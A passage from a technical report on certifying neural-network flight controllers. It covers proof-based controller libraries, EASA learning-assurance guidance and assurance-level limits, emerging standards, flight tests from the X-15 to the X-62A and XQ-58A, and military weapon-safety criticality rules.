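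The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a single number calculated from the vehicle's errors in position, speed and so on, which behaves somewhat like energy. Whenever this number reaches a certain limit, each of the 81 controllers stops it from rising further. Switching controllers doesn't change the number, because the vehicle's state is the same immediately before and after. The number therefore stays within the limit, which keeps the errors bounded, whatever order the controllers are chosen in, even a random one.

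Restricting the network to the library removes training variance from the safety argument. Two training runs may produce networks that make different choices, but the same proof covers both because they choose from the same library. The proof also covers the random choices a network makes during training. The software that enforces the restriction still has to be trustworthy. Tsai and colleagues trained five networks with different seeds and tested them alongside a fixed controller and a random chooser, starting at various distances from the limit. None crossed it in 700 simulated flights.

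In calm conditions, learning improved performance only slightly. The average hover error was 10.9 millimetres, compared with 13.3 for one fixed controller from the middle of the library. In a wind of 2 metres per second, the learned version reached its target on time in 82% of flights, while the fixed controller did so in all of them. The shared proof also limits how much the controllers can differ. When the researchers tried a library with a wider range of reactions, each controller was stable alone, but their method found no Lyapunov function that worked for all of them.

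They then tested how often each version stayed physically safe in conditions that the proof doesn't cover:

| Condition | Fixed controller | Learned choice, certified library | Learned choice, wider library |
|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60-millisecond sensor delay | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Delay, wind, noise and model errors | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The wider library may have failed because its strongest controllers tolerate less delay, rather than because it lacked a proof. Tsai and colleagues say that these results are empirical and do not extend the guarantee. The proof assumes that the model of the vehicle is exact and that the motors never reach their limits. "Safe" here means only that the tracking errors stay within set bounds. All the flights were simulated, and with a delay of 100 milliseconds, every version became unsafe, including the fixed controller.

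## What do civil aviation authorities require of a neural network?

Tests, proofs and backup controllers help a manufacturer only if an authority accepts them as evidence. DO-178C includes no method for judging training images or learned weights, so authorities have had to work out what else to ask for. EASA's detailed answer so far consists of guidance and draft rules.

EASA set out its process in March 2024, in Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning that deals mainly with supervised learning. Until formal rules exist, EASA can apply the guidance to a particular product through the documents of that product's certification project.

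### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. On the way down, they refine the requirements from aircraft to system to code, and on the way up, they test the code, the system and the aircraft against those requirements. EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. The first V runs from the requirements through the data to training, and ends with tests of the trained network. The second covers converting the network into avionics software or hardware, and ends with tests of the installed version.

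Suppose a manufacturer takes the height-holding network through this process, training it on recorded flights. The manufacturer starts by defining the ODD, perhaps height errors from −100 to 100 metres and rates of climb from −5 to 5 metres per second. For a camera network, the ODD would also cover image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The range of one quantity may depend on the value of another. The ODD can be narrower than the range of conditions in which the whole system operates, but then something else has to handle the rest. EASA also wants requirements for monitoring whether the network is inside its ODD and for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

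The manufacturer then writes requirements for where the data come from, how accurate they must be, how people label them, and how to prevent corruption. Engineers must be able to trace every data set back to its source and repeat each processing step.

The data also have to be complete. In an earlier example, the rate of climb was one-twentieth of the height error in every recorded flight, so two networks that behaved very differently in a gust passed the same tests. One method EASA suggests is to divide the input space into boxes and count the data points in each. In the example, dividing the ranges of height error and rate of climb into ten each gives 100 boxes. The recorded flights fill only the ten along the diagonal and leave 90 empty, so engineers would have seen the gap before training a network.

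With six inputs, the same method gives a million boxes, and nobody can list the possible backgrounds of an image this way. EASA concludes from MLEAP, a research project it managed, that engineers must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and a lot of expert judgement.

EASA also asks for representative data, meaning data with the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in service. The two requirements can conflict. A strong gust that occurs on one flight in 100,000 would appear only ten times in a representative set of a million flights, which may be too few to train or test the network on.

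Next, the manufacturer splits the data into three sets. Engineers use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare candidates during development, and the test set to verify the result. For safety-related applications, the test set must have no data point in common with the other two. Consecutive video frames count as different data points even though they are almost identical, so a test set can meet this condition and still closely resemble the training data. Holding back whole flights would be safer. EASA prefers real test data, with artificial data to fill gaps, but when a network replaces an accurate existing model, all the test data can come from that model.

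Before training, engineers record the type of network, the learning algorithm, the error measure, the method of choosing the starting weights, and the hardware and software. They also state how well the network must perform on each data set. After training, they run the network on the test set and check its behaviour against the requirements.

They then convert it for the avionics computer, which may mean generating C code or storing the weights with fewer digits. They must identify how the two computers differ and show that the conversion preserved the properties they verified. An error budget like the one Valot and colleagues proposed would be one way to do this. Finally, they rerun the test set on the installed network and verify the complete system by conventional methods.

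EASA expects teams to repeat parts of this process many times. A team that fails the final test, retrains its network and then runs the same test again is gradually fitting the network to the test data, so it needs new test data to produce the evidence it submits.

### What the process does about non-determinism

The guidance doesn't use the four meanings of non-determinism as headings, but it has requirements for each of them, and for the missing specification.

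| Difficulty | What EASA asks for |
|---|---|
| Execution non-determinism | A record of the training hardware and software, an assessment of how the avionics computer differs, and repeat tests on the installed network |
| Training variance | Limits on variance, a stated method for choosing starting weights, and evidence that training is repeatable |
| Input sensitivity | Measures of stability and robustness, with an acceptable level for each |
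| Online adaptation | Confirmation that the system cannot learn in service |
| Missing specification | A defined ODD, data requirements, and a bound on how much worse the network may do on new data |

In the second row, "variance" is the statistical term for how much the trained network would change with different training data. A manufacturer could measure this and still miss the effect of the random seed, so it would be sensible to vary both the data and the seed.

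EASA requires "model robustness and stability metrics and acceptable levels" for input sensitivity. Stability concerns small disturbances within the ODD, and robustness concerns adverse conditions. If the height sensor can be wrong by 0.5 metres and the climb sensor by 0.1 metres per second, the toy network's command can shift by at most 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.135 degrees. If the acceptable level is 0.2 degrees, engineers can prove that the network passes for every input. For a large image network, they would have to rely on samples or on proofs about individual images.

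The applicant chooses the acceptable level because it depends on the use. The toy network would fail if its makers had chosen 0.1 degrees. To defend either figure, they have to show how large a command error the aircraft can tolerate in the closed loop.

EASA's objective on generalisation is that "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." These bounds limit the gap between the error rate during development and the error rate in operation. EASA concedes that, for large networks, the bounds from statistical learning theory are often too loose unless the manufacturer has an unreasonable amount of data. For now, it allows bounds based on test results, which don't depend on the size of the network. This makes the objective achievable, but the rule of three again determines how much testing is needed.

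DO-178C does not apply the failure-rate limits for each level to software. If an authority applied them to a neural network, a level C function, with a limit of about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, would need 300,000 failure-free hours of representative data. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could record that in a year. The same fleet would need a century for level B, where the limit is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

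### Limits on criticality

EASA sets the same limits, but for a different reason. It will at first accept networks trained by supervised learning only at level C or below, because experience is limited and there are no accepted ways yet to meet some objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, the limit is level D.

A separate scale describes how much authority the system has. At Level 1 it assists a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2 it can act on its own while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3 it has full authority, with a person monitoring from a distance or not involved. A network that moves the elevator while a pilot watches would be at Level 2, and its DAL would still depend on what happens if it fails.

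Issue 02 also rules out reducing the assurance level of items inside the learned part of a system. This affects designs that use two networks to check each other.

### Reading runway signs at levels D and C

Dmitriev and colleagues applied their proposal for low-criticality software, described in the first section, to a system that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. At level D, treating the frozen network as the low-level requirement was enough to satisfy the existing DO-178C objectives.

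To reach level C, one design used two dissimilar networks side by side, with added controls on the training data. ARP4754A allows two independent parts at level D to support a level C function, so neither network has to meet the level C objectives alone.

The benefit of using two networks depends on how often they make mistakes together. Suppose each misreads one sign in 100, and the system displays a reading only when they agree. If the mistakes are independent, both networks will be wrong on about one sign in 10,000, and the system will catch some of those errors because the two readings differ. If they share one mistake in ten, both will be wrong on about one sign in 1,000. The system will also show nothing for nearly 2% of signs, because the networks disagree.

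The case study shows a way to meet the American and European industry guidance, but EASA's ban on reducing assurance levels would seem to rule it out if both networks belong to the same learned part. Each network would then have to reach level C on its own.

The method doesn't extend to level B. ARP4754A would require either level B work on one of the two parts or level C work on both, and a network can't meet the ordinary level C objectives as long as nobody can review its low-level requirements. Level A is even harder. A manufacturer can run a conventional level B monitor alongside the network, but that is runtime assurance, and the safety case then depends on the monitor.

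### The first products

Daedalean, a Swiss company that worked with EASA on the CoDANN reports about neural networks, has developed a camera-based system that detects other aircraft. The system was expected to be certified in early 2026. The task suits a first application because the system points out traffic and the pilot decides what to do.

Public accounts from later in 2026 don't establish that this happened. In a paper that September for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said industry was exploring assistance to aircrew, and it listed no approved product among recent results. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from the same week, describes a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, but only as a finalist in an EASA competition. The traffic detector therefore can't yet serve as a precedent for a particular DAL. Even its approval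 at level C would give little indication of what an authority would require of a network that moves the control surfaces.

### The state of the rules in Europe

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AVweb, it sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. The proposed rules build on the 2024 guidance, as EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, had specified.

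Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to connect the general standards to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but AVweb still described it as a future step in September. Until both proposals are in force, a manufacturer has to agree with EASA, project by project, on the requirements for a network.

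The guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of the rules. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper appeared on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says that it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. (Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit rules and facts.)

The addition of reinforcement learning matters for flight control because a controller trained this way produces its own data by trial and error in a simulator. The evidence in Issue 02 centred on three fixed data sets, but for such a controller it must also cover the simulator, the reward and the range of scenarios.

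The draft may also relax the limits on assurance levels. According to a personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft would allow a one-level reduction for a system that makes operations safer overall, after review by an EASA board, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. The reasoning is that conventional certification counts the harm a system can do when it fails but not the accidents it prevents.

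### The joint industry standard

Manufacturers also need an agreed method of meeting the authorities' objectives, like the one DO-178C provides for conventional software. A joint committee of EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, has been working on one since 2019. It will be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The standard is late. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the publication target. In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the document as under development. The working group's page now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

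Even then, some work will remain. EUROCAE has scheduled for June 2027 the supporting information, the worked use cases and a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Makers of learned flight controllers will probably have to wait longer than makers of image classifiers.

### The American approach

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA sets out principles rather than a list of objectives for applicants. Under these principles, the agency should work within the existing certification system, begin with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people and organisations that design and operate AI systems.

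Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency has since begun to name the network characteristics that applicants will have to address, including sensitivity. The agency also heard the presentation on the joint standard at a technical meeting it held in August 2025. In July 2026, Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* described the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance to adapt existing standards.

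### Controllers that keep learning

EASA, like the FAA, separates frozen networks from those that learn in service. Under Issue 02, EASA does not accept systems capable of online learning, and the applicant must confirm that the system lacks this capability.

An adapting controller is still deterministic if the rule that changes its weights involves no randomness, because the same history of sensor readings then always leads to the same command. But it is harder to check, because the command depends on that history as well as the present reading. Checking the toy network at 100 values of each of its two inputs takes 10,000 points. If its eight weights could also change, checking 100 values of each input and weight would take 10²⁰ points.

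A manufacturer could reduce the problem by letting only one gain change, and only between fixed limits. Engineers might then prove that the loop stays stable for every permitted value and rate of change. The controller would still adapt in service, but only within a range known in advance. Raguse and colleagues used a similar idea when they kept the weights fixed and limited the estimates that the controller updated in flight. It is unclear whether EASA would count that as online learning, since its definition includes "adaptive learning" without saying how much has to change.

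For networks that stay frozen in flight, EASA recommends comparing data recorded in service with the training data. This can reveal "model drift", a gradual shift in operating conditions away from those the network was trained for, so engineers can tell when to retrain it on the ground.

### Overarching Properties

The FAA has also sponsored work on a different way of arguing for approval. Instead of asking whether the developer completed a list of activities, it asks whether the product has three general properties, known as the Overarching Properties:

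- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what people actually need.
- **Correctness:** the product does what that description says, under the conditions it can be expected to meet.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

This approach doesn't call for low-level requirements as such, so it removes the formal obstacle that stopped the runway-sign reader at level D. For the height-holding network, the statement of intent could be the rule about two metres and four seconds. Engineers could prove correctness because the network is small.

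Innocuity is much harder to show for a large network, because it has no separate lines of code that a reviewer can remove when no requirement explains them. If the network also responds to a scratch on the camera lens, that response is spread over many weights that serve other purposes too. Engineers can't isolate it, so they have to use tests and limits on the output to argue that no such response is dangerous.

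The flexibility also makes the authority's job harder. Because the three properties are broad, the authority has to judge every argument on its merits, and it needs staff who can recognise a weak one. A fixed list of objectives would also assure applicants that they all face the same demands.

### Ordinary software, new objectives or exclusion

Some engineers would treat a frozen network as ordinary software. They can point out that it is a fixed function and that conventional methods can verify the code that runs it. DO-178C already has rules for tables of data that a program loads separately, and the weights could be one such table. But someone must show that the values in the table are correct, and nobody can say what a particular weight should be. The runway-sign study suggests that the argument works at level D but is not enough on its own at more critical levels.

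EASA holds that learning needs its own objectives. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency contrasts its approach with treating AI "as a simple software update". If most mistakes enter through the data and the training, evidence should come from there too. But setting a new objective, such as the bound on generalisation, doesn't provide a method of meeting it.

Authorities can also keep networks out of the most critical functions, as EASA does for now alongside its new objectives. This restriction is easy to defend for a large image network. It is harder to defend for a small network that reproduces an existing table, because a computer can check every entry, while nobody can check a conventional program against every input. Cofer suggests that networks with a few well-understood inputs could support functions up to level A, which conflicts with EASA's limit. They disagree about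 whether an authority should set one limit for the whole technology or base the limit on the strength of the reference that a network can be checked against.

### Can process evidence replace a specification?

DO-178C relies largely on evidence about how people developed the software, and authorities accept that evidence in place of a measured failure rate. Learning assurance likewise examines how people built the network instead of how often it fails, so that alone is not a reason to dismiss it.

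In a conventional project, however, a reviewer can follow the chain from requirements to code. The records of a W-shaped process establish that the data were good and that the network did well on the test, but not why it gives a particular command. Even if a team carries out every step properly, many possible networks would pass, as D'Amour and colleagues showed.

The ODD fills part of this gap. According to the blog post on Proposed Issue 03, EASA calls the declared conditions a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't trace an output to a requirement can at least show that the input was the kind the network was built to handle. But this works only for conditions that someone thought to list. Suppose nobody listed dirt on the lens, and all the pictures came from clean cameras. Every box in the completeness check could be full, and the network could pass its tests, even though neither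 the training set nor the test set had any pictures taken through a dirty lens.

Process evidence is therefore most convincing where engineers have labelled answers to test against and can collect enough data to measure a failure rate as low as the function requires. Many advisory systems at levels C and D meet both conditions. At levels A and B, the tests would take too long, so the manufacturer needs something else to serve as a specification, such as a complete reference table, a proven limit on the output or a conventional monitor. A flight controller trained by reinforcement learning has neither labelled answers nor a table, and its good scores come from the simulator it trained in unless engineers test it elsewhere.

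## What happened when neural networks flew real aircraft?

The earliest flight tests with neural networks involved online adaptation. Engineers were wary of these tests because an adaptive controller without a neural network had already contributed to a fatal crash.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. Control surfaces have far more effect in dense air than in thin air, so the right controller gain changed greatly during each flight. One of the three X-15s had a controller that set its own gains. It raised each gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it.

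On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance upset the aircraft's systems during the climb. The pilot, Michael Adams, drifted off his heading, and the aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin but began to pitch violently up and down as it fell into denser air. The controller failed to lower its pitch gain while the control surfaces were already moving as fast as they could. The oscillation broke up the aircraft, and Adams died.

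In the simplified height loop described earlier, a gain of 0.5 is stable and anything above 2 is not. If denser air makes the elevator five times as effective, an unchanged gain of 0.5 acts like 2.5, and the oscillation grows. The adaptive controller didn't start the spin, but it kept the aircraft from recovering afterwards.

### Networks that compensated for damage

In December 1998, Boeing and the US Air Force flew a neural network twice on the X-36, a remotely piloted, tailless fighter built at about a quarter of full size. The network corrected a conventional controller's commands to compensate for simulated failures of the control surfaces. The two flights showed that the idea could work, but were too few to measure its reliability.

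NASA then tried a similar design on a crewed F-15. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe a conventional controller that calculated how to move the control surfaces and a network that added corrections when the aircraft didn't respond as expected. Each of the network's weights, *W*, changed in flight according to a rule of the form

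dW/dt = −G × (Z × B + L × |Z| × W)

where *B* is the input that the weight multiplies, *Z* measures the error in following the pilot's commands, and *G* sets the speed of learning. The term with *L* pulls the weight back towards zero. For a constant input, the two terms cancel when the weight's size reaches B/L, so with an input of 1 and an *L* of 0.5 it can't grow beyond 2. The designers also had a proof that the weights and tracking errors stay bounded.

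The network ran on research hardware with no redundant channel, so the engineers worried most about a hardover, in which a faulty command drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. Their first safeguard returned the aircraft to conventional control whenever it left a set flight envelope. The narrower of two envelopes allowed an angle of attack between −4 and 12 degrees, an altitude between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, and a load of up to 2.1 g.

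In simulation, this monitor disengaged the network too late during one hardover. It acted at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. During a hardover in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached the monitor's limit, so the monitor never acted.

Larson and colleagues therefore added a floating limiter, a moving window around the network's command. The command could change at full speed inside the window, but the window moved slowly. If the command stayed at one edge, the limiter slowed it and signaled the network to stop learning. If this lasted a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the limiter disengaged the network. Stopping the learning presumably avoided the problem Raguse and colleagues later encountered, in which a learned component works against its own safety filter.

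To test the limiter, the engineers simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one case the limiter cut the peak acceleration from 11 g to about 2.5 g. The team would not normally fly a test condition if any simulated hardover put more than 80% of the design load on the airframe. In a few cases, the limiter was too strict and disengaged the network almost at once.

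The flight results are less informative about the network than the preparations are. In the one comparison that Larson and colleagues report, the left half of the tailplane locked 7.5 seconds into a manoeuvre. Engineers replayed the pilot's recorded stick and pedal movements in the simulator, and the simulated motion matched the flight well, except possibly for the network's small yaw correction. The match is evidence that the simulator was accurate at one speed and height, but it doesn't show that the network helped the pilot. NASA's flights with an earlier version produced mixed evidence on whether it helped. With a tail surface locked, adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but pilots ran into a tendency to oscillate in roll.

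### Learning to control a business jet from nothing

The F-15's network adjusted a controller that already worked. A German and Dutch team tried a more ambitious approach on a Cessna Citation II, a twin-engine business jet, using reinforcement learning but no neural network. Their controller estimated a simple linear model of the aircraft in flight and improved its commands by using the model to predict future errors. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, report 21 trials in November 2022 and August 2023.

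The controller started each trial with no information about the aircraft, because the researchers erased what it had learned in the previous one. It spent 20 to 25 seconds learning from the aircraft's response to preset movements of the control surfaces, and then had to follow a target rate of pitch or roll.

Five trials missed the specification. In two of them, the controller learned parts of the model with the wrong sign, and in one of those it gave inverted commands. Learning in service is dangerous because a controller that learns the wrong direction for the aircraft's response will push harder the wrong way as the error grows.

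All five failures came in the first ten trials, when the controller learned its model, trained and then flew in separate stages. The last 11 trials, in which it kept learning while it flew, all met the specification, including those with the landing gear down or the flaps out. The team also gained experience as the trials went on, so continuous learning may not explain all of the improvement. The tests covered one axis at a time, from steady flight at 2,000 metres or higher, and Konatala and colleagues did not study the interaction with a pilot.

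### Dogfights in the X-62A

The best-known flights with neural networks were on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified to imitate other aircraft. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, several organisations trained software agents to dogfight, using reinforcement learning as a main method. The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. According to Kohler, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in the process.

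That number shows how little the team relied on approving a finished program. It doesn't measure how much the networks changed, because retraining can alter every weight without changing any code.

The team could work this way because the aircraft's safety system stayed the same. The Air Current reports that this system of "safety trips", which dates from the 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the flights were therefore "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. This is a form of runtime assurance in which a person is the final backup.

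The U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, flown by agents from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Engineers could switch agents in minutes, and could update one from flight data and fly it again within hours. An official from the laboratory said the safety trips were the key to working this quickly.

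The AI agents faced increasingly dangerous opponents. In December 2022 these existed only in software. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the X-62A let the programme skip a planned stage with smaller aircraft. The agents later flew against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to nose-to-nose attacks. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and they had been flying straight at each other, they would have collided in 1.1 seconds. A pilot could hardly have noticed and corrected a bad turn in that time, so safety depended on keeping the aircraft on separate paths before they got so close.

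Shield AI, one of the companies, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that the rules required pilots to break off the fight below 10,000 feet or within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. From 10,000 feet above the ground, even an aircraft descending at 300 metres per second has about ten seconds before impact. Software from Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, connected the agents to the aircraft, simulated their weapons and monitored the training rules.

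Before an agent flew a real aircraft, Shield AI expected it to win more than 90% of its simulated fights from an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% from a defending one. Those thresholds measure skill, but an agent could meet them by flying too close to its opponent, so the team needed separate safety rules.

The pilots at first found the agents too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately. Seeing how an agent behaves can also reveal a missing requirement. In this case, nobody had specified how fast the agent could approach, and a pilot had to see the result to know what to ask for.

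### Gaps in the safeguards of an uncrewed jet

Air Force testers published a more critical account of another aircraft, the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet flown by agents trained with deep reinforcement learning in July 2023. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) explains how the team looked for hazards before the flight. They treated the network as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards would be enough.

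The agent commanded the roll rate, the throttle and the acceleration at right angles to the wings. The analysis found weaknesses in three of the arrangements around it:

| Arrangement | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Limiters keep each command between a minimum and a maximum | They allow dangerous combinations of commands, and oscillations that grow |
| The aircraft disables the agent outside set altitudes and airspeeds | Testers could not easily change the bounds, so they could test the mechanism only by flying to the real limits |
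| A remote pilot can disable the agent | The display did not show directly whether the agent was in control |

Suppose the limiter allows roll rates of up to 30 degrees per second in either direction. An agent that rolls left and right at 10 degrees per second, then 20, then 30, never exceeds the limit, although its control is plainly failing. To detect this, a limiter would have to store earlier commands, as the F-15's floating limiter partly did.

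Bowers and Thomas conclude that the safeguards were "effective but imperfect" and would not have prevented every likely problem. Developing the aircraft and the agents in separate programmes probably made such gaps more likely. The team closed the gaps with extra test procedures because the aircraft's design was already fixed. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design, when engineers can still change the limiter.

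### Differences between simulation and flight

DARPA says that in December 2022 the X-62A behaved somewhat differently than it had in simulation, but doesn't describe how. Shield AI also says that simulation and flight did not match exactly. Experiments with small drones show more concretely what can go wrong.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small aircraft trained to chase a target. Its first flights under the learned controller were difficult. The controller had received data 40 to 50 times a second in training, but in the early flights it received telemetry only 10 to 20 times a second. At 10 readings a second, a command can depend on information a tenth of a second old, and such delays reduce a control loop's stability margin. The aircraft later intercepted stationary and moving virtual targets. It tended to turn back sharply after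 flying through a target because it did not stop after an interception.

In the Norwegian experiment described in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021), an automatic controller handled the throttle during training, but a pilot or a different autopilot handled it in flight. The network controlled the drone's roll and pitch on two days in September 2021. One day was calm, and the other had an average wind of 12.5 metres per second, about 70% of the drone's cruising speed. A simulator has to reproduce both the aircraft and the gusts of such a windy day.

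Lockheed Martin has since tried to measure the mismatch between simulated and live behaviour during flight. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the company trained an agent on billions of simulated missions, and that Test Pilot School students gave feedback on software that compares the two behaviours. The company claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" from over 100 test points. A test point is a planned manoeuvre or measurement, and one flight can include many, so the figure doesn't show how many flights took place.

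### Real sensors and operational fighters

In the early X-62A tests, the agents did not have to find their opponents with the aircraft's own sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists real sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things the aircraft had yet to include.

The Air Force has begun to fill the first gap. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that agents intercepted airborne targets 27 times in eight flights in April 2026, using live data from an infrared sensor. This exposes the controller to missed detections and noisy measurements that a perfect data link would not have. The Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not give the number of attempts or indicate that the targets tried to escape.

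A parallel programme that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft and tested stricter safety rules meant to keep an agent within limits its users set. These rules could catch a problem before the aircraft reaches a safety trip. Kohler does not say how often the rules intervened or whether an agent ever got past them.

Other tests use aircraft closer to those in service. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter three times with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D. The Gripen E keeps its flight-critical software separate from its mission software, which makes it easier to add an agent without changing the basic flight controls.

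The US Air Force's VENOM programme flew F-16s in July 2026. It uses operationally configured fighters as testbeds, whereas the X-62A is a one-off with a safety system built for experiments. VENOM therefore has to show that comparable protection works on aircraft not designed to carry unproven controllers.

### How much the X-62A proved

Kohler writes that the 2023 dogfights proved non-deterministic AI can be used safely in aerospace. This claim is reasonable if it refers to the whole aircraft, including its safety trips, its restricted airspace and the pilots aboard. The test pilots never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights, and the school's commandant told The Debrief that the agents broke none of the training rules.

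The flights provide much less evidence about how often an agent would fail on its own. Even if nothing went wrong on any of the 21 flights, the failure rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The Air Force has not published the total flight time, but even at two hours per flight it would be 42 hours, which allows one failure in 14 hours. Trimble reports in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* that DARPA's tests in December 2022 took place "over a 17-hr. period". If that means hours in the air, those tests alone would allow one failure in about six hours.

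Even these weak bounds are too optimistic, because they treat the agents as a single product. Several organisations supplied agents, and engineers kept changing them, so no one version flew all 42 hours. All 42 hours can be combined for the safety trips, which stayed the same throughout and had already been used for decades.

A pilot may never touch the switch because the agent flies well, or because the automatic system keeps stopping it in time. Outsiders can't tell which from the public accounts, which don't include how often the safety trips disengaged each agent or how close it came to the limits at other times.

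The dogfights don't settle anything about non-determinism either. Engineers updated the agents between flights, which suggests that each network was frozen while it flew. A frozen network is deterministic unless it chooses its actions at random. The tests did show a way to fly software whose behaviour nobody could fully predict, and that unpredictability may be what the Air Force meant by non-determinism.

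The flights support the claim that learned agents can control a fighter through hard manoeuvres near another crewed aircraft, while trusted equipment and a pilot keep the fighter within its limits. That is a good reason to allow more supervised flights, but not enough to justify removing the pilot, because a safety trip on the X-62A only steadies the aircraft, and a person then has to fly it home.

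## How are weapons that contain learned components assured?

The X-62A's safety trips give control back to a pilot. A missile has no pilot, and it does damage even when it works as intended. A civil authority refuses a design that misses the required level of safety, but a military official may accept the remaining risk if the weapon is useful enough. An enemy also looks for conditions that the weapon handles badly, so the conditions it meets in service are not a random sample. People can also die because a weapon doesn't fire. A ship's defensive gun that waits until it is certain may avoid shooting down an airliner but also fail to stop a missile.

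### Severity and control

The main US standard for this work is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). It defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", rather than setting one failure rate that every weapon must meet.

Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. A hazard that could kill someone is rated catastrophic. Its risk is high if it will probably occur at some time in a weapon's life, serious if the chance is remote (less than one in 1,000 over that life, in the standard's example figures), and medium if it is improbable (less than one in a million). A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a serious one needs approval from a more senior executive, and a high one from the service's top acquisition official.

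Software doesn't fit this scheme, for the same reason that DO-178C doesn't use failure rates. LDRA, which sells software testing tools, quotes a passage saying that nobody can estimate the reliability of software as they can for hardware. Under the standard, engineers therefore assess how severe the hazard is and how much control the software has over it. Smith says in a presentation on fault trees that analysts usually set the probability of a software failure to 1 to be conservative. If analysts assume that a network always picks the wrong target, the rest of the weapon has to prevent the strike.

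According to a briefing from NDIA, a US defence industry association, engineers start from a hazard, place the software in one of five control categories, and combine that category with the hazard's severity to get a criticality index. The index determines the minimum analysis and testing they must do.

### One hazard through the tables

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft carries a bomb and a network that recognises vehicles in camera images. The hazard is that the aircraft bombs a friendly vehicle, which is catastrophic. The category depends on what must happen between the network's output and the bomb's release.

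| Design | Control category | Criticality index | Least work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's answer releases the bomb, and nothing can intervene | 1, autonomous | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| The same, but an independent safeguard has time to stop the release | 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | The same |
| The network proposes a target, an operator must command the release, and independent safeguards cover each dangerous condition | 3, redundant fault tolerant | 2 | The same, without the analysis of code |
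| The operator decides from other sources, and the network adds information | 4, influential | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |

Giving someone a veto reduces the assurance work if the worst outcome is a serious injury, but not if it is death. When the hazard is lethal, the work decreases only if the bomb can't leave the aircraft without a separate action by someone or something other than the network.

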